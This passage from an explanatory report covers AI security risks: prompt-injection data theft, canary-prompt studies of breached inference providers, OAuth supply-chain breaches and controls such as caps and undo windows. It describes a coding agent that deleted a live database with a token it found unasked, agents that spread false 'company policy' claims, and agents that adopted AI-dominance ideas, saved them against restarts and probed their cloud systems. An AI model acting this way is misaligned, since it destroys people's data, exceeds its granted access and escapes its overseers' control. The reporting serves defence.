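Willison notes that vendors fixed almost all of the earlier flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the researchers had used to get data out. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot included removing certain links and embedded images from outside messages. Such repairs stop the known attack, but the model will still follow instructions in a stranger's text, so a researcher who finds another route can often repeat the theft.

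Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, a Google programming tool built around the Gemini model. According to Willison's summary, a web page offering help with some software contained instructions in type one pixel high. Gemini read them, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browsing agent to send them to a malicious site. Like EchoLeak, the attack combined hidden text, private data and an outgoing web request.

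Willison's list of blog posts about the trifecta had 21 entries when he added the Antigravity case and 30 after July 2026. The list includes commentary on new products as well as attacks, so its growth is only weak evidence of how common the flaws are, though it does suggest that vendors have not eliminated the problem through design.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside material from internal material inside the prompt, for example by putting markers around every email from an external sender and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. This probably makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule one out, because the model receives the markers as more text. A stricter option, which Microsoft's patches reportedly allow, is to keep outside email away from Copilot in certain settings, though its answers will then omit anything in those emails.

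### What staff send to outside services

Employees can also expose data without an attacker being involved. A trainee who wants help with a difficult letter can paste it into a free chatbot, along with the client's name and bank details. Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. Approval reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the surveyors' official assistant uses a model on another company's computers, it sends that company the passages its search finds for each question.

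Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), at New York University, observe that sensitive documents reach AI vendors through routine uploads, while most security tools monitor only the organisation's own devices and network. Once the vendor has readable text, the organisation knows little about what happens to it. They propose planting realistic documents with hidden identifiers so that uploads can be traced.

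Some governments forbid the most sensitive uploads. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that Taiwan's central government barred its staff in October 2023 from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. Hong Kong issued a similar instruction to its departments in July 2026. These rules only work if staff recognise confidential information while trying to finish a task, and they don't protect text that staff have already sent.

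A prompt may also pass through more companies than the sender realises. OpenRouter, for example, accepts requests for many AI models and passes each one to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers. The provider may forward the request again. Every company that handles the request can read the prompt and the reply.

Customers can often ask for Zero Data Retention, which means the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The setting depends on the company that receives the prompts keeping its promise, and until recently customers had little way to check whether it did.

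### Dragos's two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, planted traceable secrets in two million AI prompts and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and retention settings had been ignored.

Dragos's researchers sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained web links and canary credentials, which are decoys that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Some of the credentials were working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had read that prompt. The researchers could then look up the model, route and privacy setting they had chosen for that prompt.

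The researchers also mapped where the prompts went. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Slightly malformed requests produced error messages containing the name of the next system in the chain. They traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

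Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, which together contained about 200 AWS keys. Some of those requests had been rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, a promise to delete prompts afterwards could not have protected them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts had been sent with the Zero Data Retention setting.

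Two hundred keys from two million prompts is one in 10,000, but this fraction is a poor measure of the danger to any particular customer, because the provider lost everything that Dragos sent it in those periods. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the provider was handling real customers' requests at the same time, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

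Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for AI processing, sellers offered the lowest price and kept logs of what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two of the prompts and entered them by hand into a Dragos test server.

An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. This finding is harder to interpret because security software often opens links automatically to check them, and Dragos also saw large US providers fetch links after a request. In response to OpenRouter's account of the research, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and visited some of them. The company has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and found no sign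 in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

A login with a planted password is much stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a planted link. The method misses thieves who read a prompt without using the planted password or link, so the count of three breached providers is a minimum. Dragos sells security products and has not named the three, but the providers' own disclosures give the general finding some support.

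OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers after its own investigation and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models). Some of those withdrawals were only precautions. OpenRouter says the research showed no breach of its own systems. Nobody has confirmed that the three providers it removed are the three that Dragos caught.

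### Why a leak keeps spreading

A firm cannot reliably take back leaked information. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, and a firm with backups can restore a deleted drawing, but nobody can make the other side in a boundary dispute forget the lowest sum that a surveying firm's client would accept. The surveying firm can ask the recipient to delete the file, and an honest one probably will, but the firm cannot check for copies.

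Dragos found that a copy of a prompt can last for weeks. Twenty-four days after its researchers sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a workplace chat on Feishu, a Chinese messaging service. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the full prompt.

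People often paste passwords and keys into emails, chats and prompts, so a thief who steals this text can break into a series of other systems. Unlike a leaked secret about a client, a leaked password can be replaced, which makes the stolen copy useless. But the owner has to replace it before the thief uses it.

The attackers in Dragos's study tested some of the stolen AWS keys within hours. They listed the accounts' stored files, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users, which would have let them return after the owner cancelled the stolen key. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense. The accounts were empty, so the attackers gained nothing, but the keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

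A thief can try stolen credentials within seconds, before any employee could notice the loss and cancel them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers baited with false AWS credentials. One thief took 17 sets and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. The case involved ordinary web servers and a single operator running a script, so it doesn't show how quickly most thieves act.

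At Together AI, a company that runs models for customers, one leaked credential exposed others. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent published a credential in one of the company's public code projects. The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, which the company had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded the prompts and tried the secrets they contained. Five of these were decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

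Together AI could cancel the credential its agent had published, but only its customers could cancel the ones in their prompts, and they first had to learn of the leak. The company disclosed it on 21 November, more than four months after the last of those dates. After the link-fetching became known, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to the affected models as exposed, search their prompts and outputs for keys and passwords, and cancel any they found.

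### Closing the exits

Even if some injections succeed, a firm can restrict where its assistant sends data. It can stop the assistant's answers from loading web images, allow web requests only to named sites, and permit email only to addresses already on the relevant client's file. Willison distrusts the alternative of filtering malicious text, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from the failures would probably do better.

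Limits on where an AI system can send data do not prevent every leak. Microsoft's list of approved sites failed to stop EchoLeak because one approved service would fetch pages from anywhere. An approved email address may also belong to the wrong person, as when the surveyors' assistant picks the wrong Harris and both men are clients. These limits do not stop the trainee from reading the salary spreadsheet on screen, and they do not protect prompts, which have to leave the firm if the model runs on somebody else's computers.

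In late 2025, Meta published a broader design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of the following within one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should approve its actions. The rule closely follows Willison's trifecta but also covers actions such as deleting files and making payments, as well as sending data out.

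The surveyors' assistant breaks the rule because it reads strangers' email, searches client files and sends replies. The firm could make it compliant by having a person send every reply, or by letting the assistant send messages freely but showing it no outside material. The second option would be awkward because the client files are full of PDFs from builders and solicitors. A single connection can supply all three properties. The mailbox, for example, holds private data, brings in untrusted content and sends messages.

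An agent that obeys the rule can still do damage. If it reads outsiders' messages and searches private files but cannot send or change anything, an instruction hidden in a message can make it give a partner a false figure, which the partner then passes to a client. An agent that has no private data but reads public enquiries and books appointments could let a stranger fill the diary for a month. An agent that never reads outside text can make an expensive mistake without any attacker being involved. The rule also covers only one session at a time, which is a weakness if the agent keeps notes, because an instruction planted in one session can take effect days later in another that looks safe.

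The Rule of Two also doesn't protect against a breach at the model's provider, such as those Dragos found. Only a model running on the firm's own machine keeps prompts off other companies' computers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* lists complete machines for this purpose, the cheapest at $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for the most sensitive work. The boundary-dispute file might be sensitive enough. But a local model would be just as likely to follow instructions hidden in a builder's PDF, so the firm would still have to restrict what the assistant could send.

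## Automation and speed

An AI agent connected to an online shop's payment system can issue refunds without the delays of manual work, so it can repeat a mistake, or follow an attacker's instruction, hundreds of times before anyone looks. A clerk doing the same job has to open each order, read the complaint, type an amount and wait for the payment screen to load. Nobody designed these delays as a security control, but they give the clerk time to wonder why the same customer has asked for nine refunds in one afternoon.

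Ordinary software can also repeat a mistake quickly. However, its programmers can test its actions before it runs, while an AI agent may choose a harmful action that nobody thought to test.

### How quickly a loss grows

A simple formula estimates the damage D from a run of harmful actions:

D = min(V, r × v × (t₁ + t₂))

V is the total value the agent can reach, r is the number of actions it takes per second, and v is the loss from each action. People take time t₁ to notice the problem and a further t₂ to stop the agent. The formula takes the smaller of the two figures because the loss can't exceed V.

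Suppose an attacker finds wording that gets the shop's AI refund agent to pay false claims. The agent pays one $40 refund every two seconds. Someone notices after 30 minutes and needs another 10 to find an administrator who can switch the agent off. In those 40 minutes, the agent pays 1,200 refunds and the shop loses $48,000. A clerk who believed the same claims but took three minutes to process each one would have paid 13 in that time, and the shop would have lost $520.

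The shop would have saved $18,000 if it had noticed in half the time, and $6,000 if it had stopped the agent in half the time. A $5,000 cap in the payment system would have limited the loss to that amount, however long people took to respond. The cap replaces V in the formula, and the agent would have reached it in just over four minutes.

The formula assumes that every action costs the same and that the agent works at a steady pace. An attacker who expects to be interrupted would take the largest payments first. How soon the shop notices also depends on the pace, because 1,200 refunds in 40 minutes look odd on any sales report. At one false refund an hour, the shop would lose the same $48,000 over 50 days and might not notice at all.

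The formula leaves out some kinds of harm. A leaked document keeps spreading after the agent has stopped, and staff may spend weeks correcting records. The shop may get some of the money back, which would reduce the loss. Switching the agent off also stops genuine refunds, so an administrator may hesitate, which lengthens t₂.

Speed of response matters least when one action can destroy everything. The loss then reaches V at once, and nobody can notice in time.

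### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X before anyone had recovered the data.

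The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this, it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage.

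The agent deleted the volume with a single request, and Railway's API required no confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored its service from the old backup, with three months of data missing. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

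The deleted data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane dated Monday 27 April, though time zones may explain the difference. The press generally describes an outage of about 30 hours, but the missing data took roughly two days to restore. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the delay seems to have come before the right person at Railway started work.

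### The founder's account and the cloud provider's

Railway gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. This account matches Crane's on the agent's request and the missing confirmation, but differs on the token and the backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token carries full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project or environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He also concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Apart from OAuth, however, the narrower tokens he describes limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed its token to manage web domains, which normally point to the live service, so even the narrowest token for that job might have let the agent delete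 the live volume.

Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, but it did little to help PocketOS's customers on Saturday, when neither Crane nor, apparently, the Railway staff Crane had reached knew it could be restored.

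Both companies had reasons to blame others. Crane blamed Cursor and, more heavily, Railway. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token was responsible. Many users on X blamed PocketOS, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Their criticism had some merit, because the company had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

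The agent made a serious error by deleting data when nobody had asked it to delete anything, using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. It also broke PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions, which were to avoid destructive commands. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Reporters called this a confession, but Live Science points out that such a system produces text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. An apology was therefore a likely reply to Crane's demand for an explanation, whether or not it described what had gone wrong.

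Although the agent's error caused the deletion, the damage was so severe mostly because of how Railway had designed its API, tokens and backups. Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The API carried it out immediately, because automated build programs relied on commands running as soon as they were called. If the API had worked like the dashboard, PocketOS might have lost a few minutes. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

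A similar case occurred in July 2025 at Replit, which sells an AI coding agent. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, said the agent deleted a live database during a coding experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and later said the data was back. Both cases ended with a recovery, so the lasting loss was much smaller than the first posts suggested, but PocketOS's customers had to run their businesses without their records in the meantime.

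### When one agent instructs another

Suppose the surveyors divide their assistant's work among three agents. One summarises incoming email, another updates the client files from the summaries, and the third prepares invoices from those files. A builder emails to say, wrongly, that a partner has agreed to halve the fee. The mail agent shortens this to "fee reduced by half", the filing agent records it, and the invoicing agent bills half the amount.

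A stranger's claim has become a company record because each agent accepted the previous one's output as fact, although none of them obviously malfunctioned. Engineers call this a cascade. Dividing dangerous permissions among several agents protects a firm only if there is a person or an independent check between them.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far one false statement spreads through a team of AI agents. They built teams with six popular software frameworks, gave one agent in each team an outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did so, even in some teams that included a reviewer. Where the agents broadcast messages to one another, this took no more than three message steps.

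In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, all the agents adopted the notice when the researchers planted it in the central agent. When they planted it in an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the error could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

Xie and colleagues describe the early spread of a false claim with three quantities. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent's message, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ measures how densely the team is connected. The error tends to grow when β × ρ > δ. If six agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 5. For this kind of network, the researchers fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so β × ρ = 1.85. After one round, one misled agent would on average become about 2.8 misled agents. Self-correction alone could not stop this growth, because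 δ can't exceed 1. The team would need fewer connections or a check that makes agents less willing to accept claims.

The near-total spread probably overstates what a chance mistake would do, because the researchers had put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative. In a separate test, they inserted false claims as ordinary messages, and a bare claim seldom reached the final product. With LangChain, one of the frameworks, it did so in at most 3.3% of runs. Adding phrases such as "per company policy" raised the figure to between 85% and 97%. An attacker therefore gains more from sounding official than from any technical method. Only one framework, CrewAI, was reasonably resistant to this wording, at 32% to 52%.

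Harmful goals spread less easily than false facts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six coding agents work on a shared project for 30 turns each. One agent had instructions to promote an idea and could only send messages. The researchers then used another model to assess from each agent's saved notes whether that agent had adopted the idea.

The largely harmless idea that the welfare of AI systems deserves serious moral concern spread among agents running every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in their notes. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Some agents abandoned their work and wrote files intended to preserve the idea after a restart. Attempts at more dangerous actions were rare.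 In 20 trials, one agent team went as far as sending commands to probe the surrounding cloud system.

A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Newer models have replaced the ones they tested. For a company, the outdated notice is probably the more realistic danger, because a warning about strange ideologies gives an agent no reason to doubt a routine message about where the sales data is now stored.

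Companies also connect their agents to those of customers and suppliers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an error or compromise can then reach a company from another organisation's agent by a path the company can neither see nor control. A mistake that spreads this way raises r in the refund formula, because several agents are acting on it, and t₂, because switching off the agent that started it no longer stops the others.

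### Attackers with agents of their own

An attacker's AI agent can also shorten the time a company has to respond, even if the company uses no AI itself. On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a post by AEPD deputy director Francisco Pérez Bes, describes the attack. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked on its own for flaws in the application and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices.

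The agency did not name the organisation or the model, and its information comes from the organisation's own notification, which the agency has yet to analyse. Pérez Bes cautions that one case does not establish a trend. For him, the important fact is that somebody used an agent to link the stages of an attack. A human intruder usually has to stop between stages to read results and decide what to try next, which gives defenders time.

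Pérez Bes thinks response procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow against an agent that examines many systems at once and adapts quickly, as Vázquez Paredes (2026) reports in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*. An agent with an over-privileged token could reach several services before the organisation notices anything unusual. This argument rests on what agents can do in general, and the Spanish breach is only weak evidence for it. But Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, cites a Google report from the same quarter which found attackers automating their searches for flaws and credentials with less human involvement.

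If a security team takes an hour to contain an intruder, a person who needs ten minutes to break into each system can break into six. An AI agent that needs one minute could break into 60, which at many companies is all of them. To limit the loss to six, the team would have to contain the agent within six minutes, and few teams could do this if somebody first has to read an alert and phone a manager. Pérez Bes therefore considers human supervision essential but wants automatic detection and containment to support it.

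### What approval can and cannot do

Companies can restore some of the pauses that automation removes. The table shows how several controls would affect the refund agent, assuming as before that the shop stops the agent after 40 minutes.

| Control | False refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | $48,000 |
| A person approves every request unread, one every five seconds | 480 | $19,200 |
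| The payment system allows one refund a minute | 40 | $1,600 |
| The payment system stops at $5,000 | 125 | $5,000 |
| The payment system holds each refund for 20 minutes | 600 | $24,000 |
| The payment system holds each refund for an hour | 0 | $0 |

Even a careless approver cuts the loss by more than half, because waiting for approval slows the agent down. A careful approver could prevent the loss entirely, but the agent makes 1,800 requests an hour, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each can check only 120. The shop would need 15 people to check them all, and paying them would leave little or no saving from replacing its clerks with the agent.

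Routine approval also gives people little reason to pay attention. If one request in 1,000 is false, someone who approves everything without reading is right 999 times and finishes much sooner. This is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's worry that people will passively click through approvals. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report claimed that some new programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. That is only an anecdote, and PocketOS is not evidence either way, because no one was asked to approve the deletion.

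If a shop asks its staff to approve only unusual requests, such as refunds above $200, they will have few enough cases to read each one properly. But an attacker who learns the threshold will ask for $40 at a time, so the shop also needs a limit on the total refunded.

The approval request must also reach a person through a channel the agent doesn't control. Crane suggests several ways to confirm a deletion, such as typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. But an agent can type the name itself, and one with access to the mailbox could answer the email. A prompt on a partner's phone would be safer, as long as it shows clearly what the agent is about to delete. A prompt reading "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" would probably not have alarmed anyone who believed the agent was working on a test copy.

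### Caps and rate limits

A spending cap works without anyone monitoring it, which makes it the most dependable control in the table. It has to be enforced by the payment system, because injected text could override a cap written into the agent's prompt. The shop also has to decide what the cap covers. Under a $5,000 daily limit, an attacker could take $50,000 in ten days, or in one afternoon if each agent has its own limit and ten are hijacked.

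Setting the refund cap involves a trade-off. If the shop normally refunds $3,000 a day, a daily cap of $5,000 leaves some room, but a faulty batch of kettles could use it up by noon and leave honest customers waiting. Someone will then raise the cap, perhaps to $50,000, and may forget to lower it.

In the table, the rate limit leads to a smaller loss than the cap because the shop noticed the problem fairly soon. At one refund a minute, the loss grows by $40 a minute, so it would pass $5,000 after 125 minutes and keep rising. The two controls work well together because the rate limit gives people time to notice the problem and the cap limits the loss if they don't.

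A rate limit or a spending cap would not have helped PocketOS. Even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed the deletion that did the damage, and a spending cap does not restrict deletions. To guard against such actions, a company has to limit what a single request can do, through least privilege or by making the action reversible.

### Actions that a company can undo

A delay before an action takes effect lets staff stop many errors before they do harm. If the payment system holds each refund for a time h, and staff can cancel everything still waiting, the loss falls to r × v × (t₁ + t₂ − h), or to zero if h is longer than the time they need. A one-hour hold would have saved the shop all $48,000, and honest customers would hardly have noticed, because card refunds take days anyway.

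Railway's 48-hour delay works in the same way. Unlike approval, it requires no action from people unless something goes wrong, so they can't grow careless about it. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway also collects proposed changes so that a person can review them together before they take effect, and it gives agents a limited set of tools with short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent ignored the tools that Railway had designed for safety and used an old route with a token it had found on the machine. An agent can get around the safeguards through any such route that remains open.

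The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. A reply explained that PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens. The customer had instead run a command within a live database, which the storage system handles as ordinary use.

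An undo window helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the window closes. PocketOS's customers noticed their missing bookings by the next morning. But if an agent deleted a surveying firm's archive of old site drawings at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour window would expire before staff returned on Monday, 63 hours later, and they might not open the archive for months. A 30-day window would suit these files better, though it would mean storing deleted files a little longer.

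Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can't recall a confidential file from a stranger's inbox, and a signed contract may bind the company even if its software has an undo function. A firm can still hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, as some email programs do, which would give a manager a chance to notice a wrong recipient. Ten minutes is a short time to catch a message that would do serious harm, so a person should probably read such a message before it is sent.

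## Shared suppliers and breaches that reach many organisations

When the surveyors' office manager clicked "allow", the company that sells the assistant received the token for the shared mailbox. The vendor keeps it on its own servers, with similar tokens from its other customers, so that the assistant can work while the office is closed. An intruder who copies all the tokens can read mail at hundreds of firms without breaking into any firm's own systems. The intruder could get the surveyors' boundary-dispute file this way even if the surveyors made no mistakes.

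### Why stolen access looks normal

A connected app usually holds two credentials for each customer. It sends an access token with every request, and that token expires fairly soon. A refresh token lasts much longer, and the vendor's software exchanges it for new access tokens. NHI Mgmt Group, which trains companies to manage the credentials that software uses, notes that anyone holding a refresh token can get new access tokens without any action by the customer. A thief with a refresh token can keep getting in until somebody revokes it.

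The system that receives the thief's requests is unlikely to refuse them, because each one carries a valid token and appears to come from an app that the customer approved. The thief therefore needs no password or code from a phone. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes a year of such thefts from Salesforce, a service in which companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. The thieves' queries often looked the same as the connected app's ordinary work and did not produce the unusual sign-ins that security teams watch for.

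Small differences, such as a new internet address or a sudden rise in the number of records requested, can still reveal a thief. But a company will notice them only if it already knows what the app normally does.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them connected it to Salesforce. Salesloft, which owns Drift, said that intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025 (CyberScoop, *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*). The intruders then got into Drift's AWS systems and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account or the AWS systems.

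According to Google analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. The analysts concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, and the exports stopped.

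Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its mail and document service for companies. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially stolen.

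In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Another Google analyst explained that a single token stolen from Salesloft had led the thieves to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. The thieves used a program to automate the exports. Salesforce spoke of only a "small number of customers", but Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, also puts the total in the hundreds.

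Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published an almost hour-by-hour account of its breach. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they counted records, studied how the support team handled its cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. At that pace, copying data from 700 companies one after another would take about 39 hours.

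Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. It doesn't ask customers to put keys or passwords in support requests, but some had pasted them in while trying to fix a problem. Staff searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services and replaced them all. They saw no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare could not replace customers' credentials for other companies' services, so it urged customers to change anything they had shared.

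Some of those customers had probably never heard of Drift. The thieves may also have used what they took from one victim to attack others. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but it may have come from another company that used Drift.

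When the campaign became public, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases they were investigating. The known harm is therefore mostly disclosed records and the work of replacing keys.

### From Context.ai to Vercel, hop by hop

In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite", whose agents could build presentations and spreadsheets and act in the user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was never a customer, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

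The attack began at Context.ai. In March 2026 the start-up found an intruder in its AWS environment, hired investigators, told one customer and shut the product down. It has not explained how the intruder got in. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied a Context.ai employee's logins in February, after the employee downloaded scripts for the game Roblox. Trend Micro presents this infection as the start of the attack. *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026) attributes that link to Hudson Rock, which seems fairer since Context.ai hasn't confirmed it.

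While inside, the attacker probably copied the OAuth tokens of some of the suite's users. One belonged to the Vercel employee. Vercel (2026) says the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there entered the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began reading customers' environment variables.

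Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the value back. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked. Each could contain a key that would let the attacker into the customer's own databases and accounts. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because the keys would still work until somebody replaced them. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply chain attack, since it passed through one supplier to reach another supplier's customers.

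Vercel has not said how many customers were involved. It described them as a "limited subset", later added a small number of accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026. A seller on a criminal forum asked $2 million for what was supposedly Vercel's source code, databases and employee records. Vercel hasn't confirmed the seller's claims, and it found no tampering with the code packages it publishes. Choda cites a Trend Micro report that a Vercel customer received notice of a leaked OpenAI key on 10 April, which is one hint that somebody may have obtained a customer's key before the disclosure on 19 April.

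The two companies agree on the attacker's route but stress different parts of it. Vercel emphasises the compromise of an outside tool, while Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both are right, and either company could have stopped the attack. Context.ai might have done so by revoking all its users' tokens as a precaution in March, but it learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken them. Shutting down the product did not cancel the permissions users had granted it at Google. However, neither company has said exactly when the attacker first used the token, so revoking it in March might already have been too late.

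### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells an AI platform that gathers information about a company's competitors, and it claims 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack*. On 11 June 2026 an intruder used an old GitHub credential to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' software. The code collected the customers' OAuth tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*. Klue had issued the credential to another company in 2022 for a limited pilot, and nobody cancelled it when the pilot ended.

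Salesforce noticed suspicious traffic and alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue replaced the tokens the same morning. The thieves had access for about a day, compared with at least ten days in the Drift campaign, but that was long enough to steal a lot of data. NHI Mgmt Group cites one victim's report that they ran almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. In the largest theft that the security company Obsidian analysed, they took about 13.9 million records.

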